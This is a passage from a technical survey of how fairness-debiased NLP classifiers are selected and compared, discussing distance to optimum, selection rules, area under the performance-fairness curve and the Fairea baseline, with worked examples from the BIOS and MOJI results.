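$$(a+b)^2 + c^2 = (a^2 + c^2) + 2ab + b^2$$

If two models have the same old distance, their first and last terms are equal, so the one with the larger performance shortfall $a$ has the larger new distance. Raising the performance target favours accurate models, and lowering it favours fair ones.

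The effect can change the ranking of methods. In the BIOS experiment described below, the models with the smallest DTO on development data have test distances to (100, 100) of 36.9 for A-ADV, 37.9 for DADV and 39.0 for ADV. If the target accuracy is lowered to 82, roughly that of the undebiased model, the distances become 24.5, 24.8 and 23.9, and ADV moves from third to first.

A lower target also risks breaking the guarantee about Pareto improvements, which holds only if no candidate exceeds the utopia point on either measure. In fairlib's BIOS results, BTEO has an accuracy of 83.83%, against 82.25% for the undebiased model. If the target were 82.25%, DTO would penalise BTEO for exceeding it. On MOJI, this would happen to every debiased model in the table. The target should therefore be the best score among all the candidates, or 1.

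The scale of each axis also affects the ranking. In the surgeon and nurse example, two reasonable ways of measuring a gap gave results that differed by a factor of two. Doubling every fairness gap in the MOJI results would give DADV a distance of 31.1 and ADADV a distance of 30.9, which would move ADADV from third place to first.

Han and colleagues advise normalising the axes when their scales differ, so that a straight-line distance makes sense. A common method is to rescale each axis so that the candidates' scores run from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on which models are compared. On MOJI, accuracy varies by only 3.4 points and fairness by 29.7, so normalising makes a point of accuracy count about 8.7 times as much as a point of fairness. ADADV would drop to seventh out of nine. Leaving out the undebiased model would shrink the fairness range to 5.3 points and lift ADADV back to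 fourth, even though ADADV itself had not changed. It is safer to set the scales before seeing any results, based on what the numbers mean to a user.

### How much better tuning was worth

The gains in the fairlib table measure the effect of better tuning and selection. The final version of the fairlib paper lists five methods that clearly beat their earlier results: BTEO, ADV, DADV, FairBatch and INLP. The largest gain was INLP's on MOJI, where its DTO fell by 15.90 to 30.30. That implies an earlier figure of 46.20, hardly better than no debiasing. On BIOS, INLP's earlier DTO would have been about 30, worse than the undebiased model's 23.17.

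These gains are much larger than most of the differences between methods. Four methods gained more than five points, while all the debiased models on MOJI except INLP have a DTO between 26.27 and 27.49, a range of 1.22.

The figures don't separate the effect of better tuning from that of better model selection. Part of the gain may also come from the choice of measure, because fairlib selects models by DTO by default and the table compares them by DTO. A model chosen by accuracy or by eye would tend to score worse on DTO even if the candidate models were just as good.

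INLP's score is also less certain than the others because it comes from a single training run, while the other scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds. INLP's results after a given number of rounds depend heavily on the seed, so averaging at a fixed number would mix very different models. Choosing the number of rounds separately for each seed would avoid that, but the fairlib team notes that it might be unfair to the other methods, whose settings stay fixed across seeds.

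### Seven rules and four winners

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the selection rule. They reused trained models from fairlib, so the methods and their tuning stayed the same. They compared four methods: INLP, ADV, DADV and A-ADV, which is ADV with a discriminator that also receives the correct class as input. They used the version of BIOS with four groups, defined by gender and the wealth of the person's home country. On this data, the undebiased model has an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness score of about 58%, which gives a DTO of about 45.7.

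Each of seven rules selects one model per method on the development data, and the table reports the DTO of each chosen model on the test data. Four of the rules are constrained by thresholds set relative to the undebiased model. For example, P@F+5% picks the most accurate model whose fairness is at least 63%, five points above the undebiased model's 58%. F@P-10% picks the fairest model whose accuracy is above 72%, ten points below the undebiased model's 82%. Bold marks the best test score under each rule, and the last column gives the method with the best DTO on the development data.

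| Rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Best on development data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** | A-ADV |
| Best performance (P) | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | ADV |
| P@F+5% | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** | DADV |
| P@F+10% | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** | A-ADV |
| Best fairness (F) | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 | DADV |
| F@P-5% | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 | ADV |
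| F@P-10% | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 | A-ADV |

Every method ranks first on the test data under at least one rule. A-ADV ranks first under three rules, DADV under two, and INLP and ADV under one each. A-ADV also ranks last under the best-performance rule and under F@P-10%. A paper that reported only one row of this table could therefore present any of the methods as the best, depending on the row.

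Scores also vary widely within one method. The DTO of A-ADV ranges from 36.9 to 62.1, a difference of 25 points, while the four methods differ by only 5 points when models are chosen by smallest DTO. Several of the chosen models do worse than no debiasing, including INLP under both rules that require a fairness improvement.

INLP shows how sharply a fairness threshold can change which model is picked. Seven rules pick only three different INLP models. Four of the rules pick a model with 81.4% accuracy and 62.4% fairness on the test data. That model's fairness is only 54.4% on the development data, so it fails the 63% threshold, and the most accurate INLP model that passes has an accuracy of only 53.8%. Requiring five more points of fairness therefore lowers accuracy by more than 26 points for INLP, compared with about ten for ADV. INLP seems to have no candidates in the middle of its curve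 that pass the threshold, so a slightly lower threshold might have made it look much better.

Under the best-performance rule, the adversarial methods have fairness scores of 58.6% to 59.5% on the test data, hardly above the undebiased 58%. The rule chooses models by accuracy, so it picked ones in which the adversary had little effect. This is a weakness when the comparison is meant to measure how well the methods debias.

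DTO can favor erratic methods because Han and colleagues average accuracy and fairness over the training runs before measuring the distance to the optimum. The average point's distance is never larger than the average of the runs' distances, and it is smaller when the runs are scattered. In an invented example, two runs reach accuracy and fairness of (35, 99) and (68, 81). Their distances are 65.0 and 37.2, which average 51.1, but their average point is only 49.5 from the optimum. This matters most for ADV under the best-fairness rule, where accuracy has a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

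Researchers who propose a method also tend to report it under one selection rule. The paper that introduced A-ADV selected models by DTO, and A-ADV wins under that rule here. This needn't be bad faith, since people tend to tune a method for the rule they plan to use. Han and colleagues propose avoiding selection by comparing the area under each method's curve. The four methods score between 39.8 and 44.5 on that measure.

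### When development and test data disagree

The last column of the table weakens the claim that every method wins under some rule. Under four of the seven rules, the best method on the development data differs from the best on the test data. INLP doesn't win under any rule on the development data. Under the best-performance rule, it has the worst development DTO of the four methods, 49.7, but the best test DTO, 41.9. Similarly, ADV wins on the test data under F@P-10% but trailed both A-ADV and DADV on the development data.

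Under P@F+5%, the ranking of DADV and A-ADV reverses between the development and test data because of a change in fairness. DADV has the better DTO on the development data (43.5 to 44.3), and A-ADV has the better DTO on the test data (39.5 to 41.0). Accuracy hardly changes for either method, but fairness rises from 67.4% to 73.9% for A-ADV and from 66.0% to 68.8% for DADV. Test fairness has a standard deviation between runs of 8.9 points for A-ADV and 4.9 points for DADV, so A-ADV's fairness lead of about five points is weak evidence that it is the better method.

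The same pattern holds for all 28 chosen models in the full results of Han and colleagues. Accuracy on the two datasets agrees to within about one point, but fairness is always lower on the development data, by 0.6 to 13.4 points. An accuracy score pools all the biographies, whereas a fairness score depends on 112 true positive rates, one for each combination of 28 professions and four groups. Many of these rates are calculated from very few people. Using the wealth label reduces the numbers further, because only about 30% of the biographies have both labels.

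Random error in small groups usually makes gaps look larger, because two groups with the same true rate will rarely show exactly the same rate in a small sample. The development set is less than half the size of the test set, so it should show larger gaps. But this noise can't easily explain the largest difference, which comes from a model with no real gaps. A later section covers the size of the resulting uncertainty.

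### A perfect fairness score for a useless model

Under the best-fairness rule, INLP reaches a fairness score of 100% on the test data (99.9997% before rounding) and an accuracy of 29.8%. This is the model from the first section that seems to classify everyone as a professor. Its accuracy is close to the share of professors in the training data, which is 29.9% (21,715 of 72,578 people).

Its DTO of 70.2 comes entirely from its low accuracy, so checking the DTO would have revealed the problem. The selection rule considered only fairness, so it favored models that fail in this way. The A-ADV models chosen by the same rule seem close to the same failure, with a fairness score of 99.0% and an accuracy of 37.9%. DADV avoided the problem and kept an accuracy of 61.8%.

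Oddly, the same INLP model has a fairness score of only 86.6% on the development data, although a model that always predicts the same class should score 100% on any dataset. Its accuracy on the development data is 29.9%, so it clearly isn't behaving differently there.

Empty cells are the likely explanation. The training set includes two female rappers and six female DJs from less wealthy countries. The training set is 65% of the data and the development set is 10%, so the expected numbers in the development set are about 0.3 such rappers and 0.9 such DJs. Both cells could easily be empty. The true positive rate in an empty cell is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the software has to substitute a value.

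The published score indicates what that was. The unrounded fairness score is 86.6368%, so the root mean square of the 28 professions' gaps is 0.13363. Squaring it and multiplying by 28 gives the sum of the squared gaps:

$$28 \times 0.13363^2 = 0.500 = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2$$

Two professions with a gap of 0.5 each, and 26 with none, would give exactly this result. Such a gap would appear if one group in each of the two professions were empty and received a rate of 0.5, while the constant model's rate for the profession as a whole was 0. (Han and colleagues add up the groups' gaps within a profession instead of averaging them, so a single empty cell contributes its full 0.5.)

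There is a simple way for code to produce a rate of 0.5. Programmers often add a tiny number $\varepsilon$ to each count to avoid dividing by zero. With no hits and no misses, the rate becomes

$$\frac{0+\varepsilon}{(0+\varepsilon)+(0+\varepsilon)} = 0.5$$

In a cell with real people but no hits, the same trick gives a rate slightly above 0, which would also explain why the test score is 99.9997% rather than 100%. All this is an inference from the scores, but it fits both closely.

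If this is right, empty cells also distort the measured fairness of useful models. A made-up rate of 0.5 produces a large gap for a model that recognises nearly all rappers and no gap for one that recognises half of them. Selection on the development set would then favour models that are mediocre at rare professions, for reasons unrelated to any group. A two-group version of BIOS is less prone to this problem because all 22 female rappers in the training data would share a cell.

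### Making the choice more reliable

The easiest way to protect against constant predictions is to require a minimum accuracy, as the constrained rules already do. F@P-10% picks an INLP model with an accuracy of 81.4% instead of the one with 29.8%. But a minimum accuracy gives weak protection on a dataset as imbalanced as BIOS. Professors, physicians and attorneys make up 48.6% of the training data, so a model that recognised only those three professions could reach nearly 50% accuracy while misclassifying everyone in the other 25. Such a model would find it harder to meet a minimum average true positive rate over professions, because its average would be only 10.7%. A model that labelled everyone a professor would average 3.6%. Requiring a minimum true positive rate for the worst-off group in each profession would be stricter still, but where a group has only two people in a profession,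 the rate would mostly reflect chance.

Publishing confusion matrices, which count how often a model predicts each profession for people of each true profession, would make such failures obvious. If a model always predicted the same profession, every column but one would be zero. Han and colleagues recommend publishing one matrix per group. For BIOS, that is 4 × 28², or about 3,100 numbers, from which a reader could recompute most fairness measures.

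Empty cells need a stated policy. An evaluation can exclude them from the average and report their number, or count them as the worst possible result. Either policy is better than a value produced as a side effect of avoiding an error. The division function in socialfoundations' *Source code for error_parity.evaluation*, part of another fairness library, has an explicit setting for the worst result.

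Pooling small cells gives more stable rates. For rappers, one could drop the wealth label and compare men with women, which would raise the expected number of people in the smallest development cell from 0.3 to about 3.4. That is still very few, so one might also merge rare professions. But pooling hides differences that a four-group analysis was meant to reveal. If women from less wealthy countries fare much worse than other women, a pooled rate will barely show it. It makes sense to pool only cells below a minimum size and to list them.

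Repeating the selection on many random splits would show how much a ranking depends on which people are in the development set. Training uses neither the development set nor the test set, so one can combine them, divide them again at random, and repeat the selection without retraining any model. If A-ADV beats DADV under P@F+5% in 55 of 100 splits, the two are practically tied, but if it wins in 95, the original test result was probably not due to the particular split. Because the splits share the same people, they can't replace new data. They also don't help with very rare occupations. The training set has two rappers, which suggests about three in the whole dataset, too few to estimate a rate however one divides them.

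A company with a real application can often derive a selection rule from its needs, such as the lowest accuracy at which a search tool is worth having. A researcher comparing methods for unknown users can't do this, and with seven rules available, may be tempted to choose one after seeing the results. The researcher should therefore fix the rule before seeing the test results, along with the thresholds, the utopia point, the scale of each axis and the treatment of empty cells. The chosen rule may still be a poor one, so it helps to report results under a few others too. In Han and colleagues' experiment, A-ADV is best under the smallest-DTO rule, but the F@P-5% row shows that it isn't best for anyone who can't give up more than five points of accuracy.

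## The area under the curve and its use in choosing hyperparameters

If the choice of selection rule determines which method ranks first, methods can instead be compared without selecting a model. Han and colleagues propose using the area under the whole performance-fairness curve, which they call AUC-PFC. An area of 100 would mean perfect fairness at every accuracy from 0 to 100%. On the four-group version of BIOS, the areas are 39.8 for INLP, 43.6 for ADV, 44.0 for A-ADV and 44.5 for DADV.

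Han and colleagues conclude that DADV is slightly better overall than A-ADV, although the two curves cross in their plot and they describe A-ADV as ahead under most conditions. A curve can be higher over most of the range and still have the smaller area under it, because the area also depends on how far apart the curves are at each point.

### Computing the area

One trains a method at each value of its trade-off hyperparameter, usually with several random seeds, and averages accuracy and fairness over the seeds, so that each value contributes one point. After removing the dominated points, one joins the rest and measures the area between the resulting curve and the accuracy axis. With straight lines between the points $(p_1, f_1), \dots, (p_n, f_n)$, in order of accuracy, the area is a sum of strips, each as wide as the step in accuracy and as high as the average fairness at its two ends:

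$$\text{Area} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (p_{i+1}-p_i)\,\frac{f_i+f_{i+1}}{2}$$

Take two invented frontiers, with accuracy first in each pair:

| Method | Fairest model | Second | Third | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, 0.88) | (0.60, 0.86) | (0.76, 0.80) | (0.82, 0.60) |
| B | (0.50, 0.99) | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.70, 0.82) | (0.82, 0.60) |

The area for A is 0.10 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.83 + 0.06 × 0.70 = 0.2618. For B it is 0.10 × 0.965 + 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.71 = 0.2697, so B is better by this measure. Dividing each area by the width of the range, 0.32, gives an average fairness score of 0.818 for A and 0.843 for B. These averages are easier to interpret than the areas, which mean little to a reader who doesn't know the range.

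### What the published areas cover

Han and colleagues don't state the range they integrate over or how they join the points, but their other results allow a good guess. They list the test accuracy and fairness of the models that the seven selection rules picked for each method. Suppose one joins each method's models with straight lines and starts every curve at an accuracy of 29.8% and a fairness of 100%, the scores of the INLP model that seems to call everyone a professor. The areas then come within 0.2 of the published ones for all four methods. (A staircase through the same points, which counts only models that someone actually trained, would give INLP 35.2.)

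| Method | Published area | Rebuilt area | Part below 61.8% accuracy | Average fairness from 72% to 81.3% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 39.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 64.6 |
| ADV | 43.6 | 43.7 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| A-ADV | 44.0 | 44.0 | 29.9 | 64.3 |
| DADV | 44.5 | 44.6 | 30.2 | 66.2 |

The rebuilt curves are only approximate, because each has at most seven models plus the starting point, but they still show how much the left end affects the area. The fairest DADV model in the list has an accuracy of 61.8%, and only a straight line connects it to the constant classifier on its left. About two thirds of DADV's area lies under that line, and about 3.3 points of its 4.6-point lead over INLP come from the same region.

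Few people would want a profession classifier with an accuracy of 45%. If the user can't accept less than 72%, the limit in the F@P-10% rule, the differences between the methods nearly disappear. DADV still leads in the rebuilt curves, but the other three are within a point of fairness of one another, with INLP slightly ahead of A-ADV. Seven points are too few to make that order reliable. The published ranking mostly reflects models that have lost 20 points of accuracy or more.

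The width of the range also helps in interpreting the published differences in area. Raising a curve by one point of fairness along its whole length adds 0.01 times the width of the range, which is about 0.005 here. DADV's lead over A-ADV is also about 0.005, so DADV is fairer by about one point on average. The lead would look much larger under the conversion given by Han and colleagues, who write that an improvement of 0.0001 in the area is equivalent to a boost of one percentage point in both performance and fairness, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. That is the area of a square one point wide and one point high, about a fiftieth of what is added by raising the whole curve one point.

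### Why straight lines are reasonable

A straight line between two points passes through combinations of accuracy and fairness that no trained model reached. The line still reasonably describes what a user could get, at least when fairness is measured by gaps in true positive rates, because the user can choose at random between the models at its two ends.

Suppose a user applies model 1 to each biography with probability $q$ and model 2 otherwise. The expected accuracy and each group's true positive rate are then weighted averages of the two models' values. If model 1 recognises 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female ones, and model 2 recognises 60% and 66%, an even mixture recognises 70% and 68%. The mixture's gap is only two points, although the models' gaps are ten and six, because model 1 favours men and model 2 favours women, so the gaps partly cancel. If both models favoured men, the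 mixture's gap would be the average of the two.

The same holds for the combined score over many groups and professions. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the two models' full lists of gaps, each with a plus or minus sign, and let the double bars stand for the calculation that turns a list into one number. For a mean of absolute gaps within each profession followed by a root mean square over professions, the triangle inequality gives

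$$\lVert q\,G_1 + (1-q)\,G_2 \rVert \;\le\; q\,\lVert G_1\rVert + (1-q)\,\lVert G_2\rVert$$

The mixture's combined gap is never larger than the weighted average, so its fairness lies on or above the straight line. This holds for expected rates, and the rates in any particular sample will vary around them.

For some fairness measures, a mixture of two models doesn't fall on the straight line between them. Suppose the fairness score is women's true positive rate divided by men's. A model that recognises 10% of both groups scores 1, and one that recognises 90% of men and 45% of women scores 0.5. If each is used for half the cases, chosen at random, together they recognise 50% of men and 27.5% of women on average. That gives a score of 0.55, well below 0.75, the average of the two models' scores.

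Randomising is easy to implement, and error_parity's *API reference* lists functions for building randomised classifiers next to those for computing fairness-accuracy frontiers. But two people with identical biographies can then get different answers by chance, which some users won't accept. For them the staircase is the right curve, because it shows the fairness of the fairest actual model that meets each accuracy requirement. In the invented example, the staircase areas are 0.250 for A and 0.248 for B, so A ranks higher. The method of joining the points can therefore change the ranking, even with the same models and the same range.

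Once mixing is allowed, the models being mixed need not be neighbours on the curve. For example, one of INLP's selected models is heavily debiased, with 53.8% accuracy and 75.0% fairness. A user could instead take a weakly debiased INLP model, with 81.4% accuracy and 62.4% fairness, and replace its answer with "professor" for a randomly chosen 53% or so of biographies. This would give the same 53.8% accuracy but raise fairness to about 82.5%.

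The undebiased model has an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness of about 58%. Even without any debiasing, the line from that point to the constant classifier has an area of 0.522 × 0.79, or 41.2 on the published scale, which is more than INLP's 39.8. The three adversarial methods beat this baseline by only 2.4 to 3.3 points. It therefore makes sense to check which methods do better than random answers before ranking them by area.

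### The derivation from distance to the optimum

Han and colleagues derive the area differently, starting from DTO, the distance between a model and the utopia point. DTO describes only one model, so they propose adding it up over the whole curve. They put the utopia point at the centre of a polar coordinate system, in which an angle and a distance locate each point. As the angle $\theta$ turns through 90 degrees, a line from the utopia point sweeps along the curve, and the line's length at each angle is the DTO of the point it touches.

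The idea works, but the formula in the appendix needs correcting. Han and colleagues write the swept area as the integral of DTO over the angle. A very thin slice of that area is almost a triangle, with a length of DTO and a width of DTO times the change in angle. Its area is half the product, so the swept area is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\pi/2} \text{DTO}(\theta)^2 \, d\theta$$

For example, if every point on the curve is 0.3 from the utopia point, the swept region is a quarter circle with area π × 0.3² / 4 = 0.071. The corrected formula gives this value, but integrating DTO without squaring it gives 0.471, which is not an area.

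The two formulas can also rank curves differently. A smaller value is better here, because the region lies between the curve and the ideal. A straight frontier that runs from a shortfall of 0.377 in accuracy alone to a shortfall of 0.377 in fairness alone has a larger area than the quarter circle (0.0711 against 0.0707) but a smaller integral of DTO (0.470 against 0.471). The rankings differ because squaring DTO gives more weight to the parts of a curve that are far from the optimum. The published areas don't seem to be affected by the mistake, since they match the ordinary area under the curve.

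Han and colleagues also argue that it makes no difference whether the utopia point is at an accuracy of 0.82 or 1, because moving it adds the same triangle to every method's swept region. That would be true if all the curves ended at the same undebiased model, but they end at slightly different ones. The triangle's height is the fairness shortfall of the most accurate model, which is 37.6 points for INLP and 41.4 for A-ADV. With a base of 0.18, the triangles have areas of 3.4 and 3.7 on the published scale. The difference of 0.3 is not negligible when the top two methods are 0.5 apart. Measuring the area under the curve directly avoids the problem because the calculation doesn't use the utopia point.

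### Partial areas

To exclude models that nobody would use, Han and colleagues propose a partial AUC-PFC, which covers only part of the curve. They illustrate it with three kinds of limit: accuracy above 0.49, fairness above 0.68, and DTO better than 0.60.

In the invented example, B has the larger area from an accuracy of 0.50 upwards, 0.2697 against 0.2618 for A. From 0.60 upwards, A has the larger area, 0.1748 against 0.1732, because the strip between 0.50 and 0.60, where B is much fairer, is left out. The curves cross at an accuracy of about 0.70, and B is fairer below that point and A above it, so a higher starting point counts less of B's advantage. A has the larger area once the starting point passes about 0.58.

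A limit on fairness can give the opposite answer. A user who needs a fairness of at least 0.85 can get an accuracy of about 0.675 from B but only 0.627 from A. These results are consistent because the users want different things. But a researcher who computes the partial area for several limits and publishes only one brings back the problem that AUC-PFC was meant to solve. Researchers should therefore choose the limits in advance, as with any other selection rule.

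Even a partial area weights every accuracy in its range equally. If the range starts at 0.60, models with accuracies between 0.60 and 0.65 count as much as those between 0.75 and 0.80, although most users would probably prefer the second group. One could instead weight the fairness at each accuracy according to how likely a user is to choose that accuracy. The partial area is the special case in which each weight is either 0 or 1. Han and colleagues mention weighting performance and fairness to express a preference, but they don't apply weights to the area.

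*Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization* (2023) argues that a comprehensive score is difficult because it is unclear how much language-modelling performance one may give up for a gain in fairness. The paper therefore presents curves. Its experiments debias a text generator with a loss that has two adjustable weights, and one curve holds the second weight at zero and tries six values of the first, from 0 to 8. The area under a curve doesn't answer the paper's objection, because it replaces a single trade-off between performance and fairness with an average over a range, and someone still has to justify the range.

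That range is also harder to set for text generators, because their performance is plotted as perplexity, which has no upper limit. Accuracy has a natural lower end, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer. With perplexity, one badly damaged model with a very high score could add more area than all the useful models together.

### Which hyperparameters an area can select

The area under the curve describes a whole curve, so it is only useful for choosing between curves. Suppose A and B in the example are the same adversarial method with one discriminator and with three. Comparing their areas is a reasonable way to choose the number of discriminators. The areas can't help in choosing $\lambda$ or the operating point, because a single point has no area, and each value of $\lambda$ gives just one point on a curve, with the operating point being one of these.

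Tuning by area does not produce a finished model, because someone must still choose a setting of the trade-off hyperparameter. *FairPOT* (2025), which describes a debiasing method based on optimal transport, plots the full range of this hyperparameter, including settings that are worse than the original model on both performance and fairness. The paper rules those settings out but leaves the choice among the rest to the decision maker, because it depends on how much that person values fairness in the application.

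Tuning therefore has two stages. The first stage runs each combination of the other hyperparameters with the same set of $\lambda$ values and computes the area on the development set over a range fixed beforehand. The second stage takes the combination with the largest area and picks $\lambda$ on the development set with a rule that suits the application, such as choosing the fairest model above a minimum accuracy. The test set is used only to evaluate the chosen model.

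The first stage should use a partial area whenever the user knows roughly which models are acceptable. Otherwise it can discard the model that best meets the user's requirement. In the example, the full area would select B, and a user who then asked for an accuracy of 0.76 would get a fairness of 0.71 by mixing two of B's models, while A has a single model with a fairness of 0.80. If the user knows the exact requirement from the start, it's simpler to skip the area and apply the selection rule to all the models at once. The area is more useful to someone who has to recommend settings for users with different needs, such as the developer of a debiasing method or software library.

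With 20 combinations of other hyperparameters, ten values of $\lambda$ and five seeds, the first stage takes 1,000 training runs. In an earlier paper, *Balancing out Bias* (2021), Han, Baldwin and Cohn first tuned the shared hyperparameters for the accuracy of the undebiased model, then kept those settings while tuning the ones specific to each debiasing method. For INLP, they chose the number of rounds last. With the numbers above, this order takes 100 runs for the 20 combinations without debiasing and 50 for the $\lambda$ values, or 150 in all. However, the best settings for an undebiased model may be poor ones for a debiased model. For instance, a learning rate that suits ordinary training might make adversarial training unstable.

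A compromise is to try all 20 combinations with four values of $\lambda$ and one seed, then run the best four in full. This takes 80 + 200 = 280 runs. It can discard a good combination by chance, but less often than a search that doesn't evaluate any debiased models.

For some methods, the sweep takes little extra computation. INLP produces a new candidate after every round, so one sequence of projections gives a whole curve. A-INLP applies its mixing weight $\alpha$ only during text generation, so changing it requires no training.

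In 2021, two years before Han and colleagues named the measure, Liang and colleagues used it to tune A-INLP. They report in an appendix that they chose the debiasing hyperparameters with the "largest area under the performance-fairness curve". They tried nine values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 0.9. For the projection, they tried six different numbers of rounds, four dropout rates and four training set sizes, from 3,000 to 7,500 examples. A full grid over those three settings would have 96 combinations, each with its own curve, but they describe the search as small and may have varied one setting at a time. They chose 6,000 examples and no dropout for both gender and religion.

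This is an appropriate use of the area, since it is used to compare projections and $\alpha$ traces the curve for each. But Liang and colleagues don't report the areas, the limits, or which of their several fairness measures they put on the axis. The choice of measure matters because an area based on the jagged global-bias curves could favour a projection with a few peaks that arose by chance. In their main results, the automatic version of A-INLP did best on the global measures, but the projection with the best curve over fixed values of $\alpha$ isn't necessarily the best one for that version.

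### Frontiers built on test data

Han and colleagues describe AUC-PFC as unaffected by model selection. It doesn't require choosing one operating point, but removing the dominated models is also a form of selection. If researchers use test results to remove them, the frontier consists partly of models that scored well on the test set by chance.

Random error in measured fairness can raise the curve substantially. Suppose ten settings have the same accuracy and a true fairness of 0.80, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.02. The frontier keeps only the setting with the highest measured fairness, which will be about 0.83 on average, so the curve can be three points too high even though no setting is better than the others. Averaging over seeds reduces the error from training but not the error from the test set, which all the seeds share.

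The solution is to choose the frontier settings on the development set and then measure them on the test set. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025), which covers ways to make closed large language models' decisions fairer by adjusting their outputs, follows this procedure. Its trade-off hyperparameter is a fairness tolerance, and it drops every tolerance whose validation results are not Pareto-optimal before computing an area from the test results. To form the curve, it adds a constant classifier as the perfectly fair end and joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

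A setting chosen on the development set may be dominated by another on the test set, which leaves a dip in the curve. Using the test results to remove the dip brings back some of the optimistic bias. The dip is useful information, because a user who had chosen that setting would have got the worse model.

*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* also states the range over which it computes the area, which makes its scores easier to interpret than those for BIOS. It measures accuracy as a function of the fairness violation, from zero up to an explicit cutoff. It normalises the area by the region above the base rate, the accuracy of a constant answer, so that this baseline accuracy doesn't make up most of the score. But the cutoff is the violation of the most accurate classifier among the configurations compared, so adding a configuration can change the range for all the others. A cutoff based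 on what a user could tolerate would not have this problem.

### Unequal sweeps

Methods with more settings on their curves have an advantage, partly because random error has more chances to increase their area. But a denser sweep would increase the area even without random error, because a straight line between two distant points cuts off part of a frontier that bulges outwards, and a model between them recovers some of that area. In the example, if A's sweep had skipped the value of $\lambda$ that gives an accuracy of 0.76 and a fairness of 0.80, its area from 0.60 upwards would fall from 0.1748 to 0.1606, below B's 0.1732. That drop is much larger than the original difference between the methods.

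Giving every method the same number of $\lambda$ values helps, but the values also need to suit each method. The same ten values could cover one method's whole curve and leave another with nine nearly identical models and one useless one. It is better to run a coarse sweep first and then add values wherever neighbouring points are far apart, with the same total budget for each method. The budget should also count runs that vary other hyperparameters, because pooling the models from 20 combinations into one frontier usually gives a method a larger area than a single combination would.

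Reporting the points along with the area lets readers check for this. The evaluation software Fairical calculates hypervolume, which for two measures is the area of the region that the models dominate. It also counts the non-dominated models and measures how widely and evenly they are spread. If one method has 40 points on its frontier and another has four with a wide gap in the middle, it makes sense to train more models in the gap before deciding which method is better.

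## Two other area measures: Fairea and Fairness AUC

Replacing some of a classifier's answers with the same label for everybody, as in the "professor" example above, makes it fairer but less accurate. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this as a benchmark that debiasing methods should beat. *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond* (Little, Weylandt and Allen, 2022) proposes Fairness AUC, a weighted area under the frontier of a set of models. Both papers test their measures mainly on tabular data (rows of facts about people, such as age and occupation) rather than on text.

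### Buying fairness by discarding predictions

Fairea takes the undebiased model and overwrites a random 10% of its predictions with the most common class in the data, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The accuracy and fairness at each step form the baseline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, train the original model 50 times, repeat the overwriting 50 times at each step, and average the results.

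For accuracy and the equal opportunity gap, one can work out the baseline without a simulation. If a share $m$ of the predictions is random overwriting, a group's true positive rate $r_g$ becomes

$$r_g' = (1-m)\,r_g + m\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 for the most common class and 0 for any other. Because $c$ is the same for every group, it cancels out when one subtracts one group's rate from another's, and every gap shrinks by the factor $1-m$. Accuracy moves in a straight line towards the share of the most common class. The baseline is therefore a straight line from the original model to one that gives everybody the same answer.

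Suppose the task for the five invented models from the first section has two classes, with 75% of people in the larger one. Model A, the original, has a gap of 0.15. Overwriting a third of its predictions would cut the gap to 0.10, the same as model B's, and lower accuracy from 0.82 to 0.797. Model B has an accuracy of 0.81, so it beats the baseline.

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | Baseline accuracy at that fairness | Region |
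|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no debiasing) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.820 | starting point |
| B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.797 | good |
| C | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.801 | poor |
| D | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.778 | poor |
| E | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.783 | poor |

Fairea sorts models into five regions. A fairer but less accurate model is "good" if it lies above the baseline and "poor" if it lies below. A model that improves on both measures is "win-win", one that gets worse on both is "lose-lose", and one that becomes more accurate but less fair is "inverted". Model D was on the Pareto frontier in the first section, but it is less accurate and less fair than a constant answer, which has an accuracy of 0.75 and no gap.

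Fairea calculates an area only for good models. This is the area of the triangle formed by the baseline and the vertical and horizontal lines from the model to it. For B, the sides are 0.0133 in accuracy and 0.0286 in fairness, so the area is 0.00019. The accompanying code, maxhort's *Fairea* repository, includes a step that normalises the scores. If this step scales both axes so that the baseline spans a distance of 1 on each, both sides become 0.19 and the area becomes 0.018.

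With a straight baseline, these triangles all have the same shape. Doubling a model's height above the baseline therefore quadruples its area, and ranking models by area gives the same order as ranking them by height. So Fairea, like ICAT and DTO, has a built-in exchange rate, which is the slope of the baseline. In the example, a point of fairness counts as much as 0.07/0.15, or about 0.47, points of accuracy.

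That rate depends on how common the largest class is. If that class made up 30% of the data, as professors do in BIOS, a point of fairness would count as much as about 3.5 points of accuracy. All four debiased models would then beat the baseline, and D would have twice B's area, even though the models had not changed.

The choice of replacement label also matters. The repository compares always using one class, always using the other, and picking one at random. Random labels would pull accuracy towards 0.50 in the two-class example, and D would pass because the baseline at its fairness would be only 0.628. Using the majority class gives the hardest baseline to beat. Real methods quite often do worse than Fairea's baseline, although *ABCFair* (2024), a later benchmark, describes it as a "worst possible" trade-off.

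### How often real methods beat the baseline

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods on three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines), with 50 random splits of the data. The methods did poorly in 49% of cases. The trade-off was worse than the baseline in 15% of cases, and the model became both less accurate and more biased in the other 34%.

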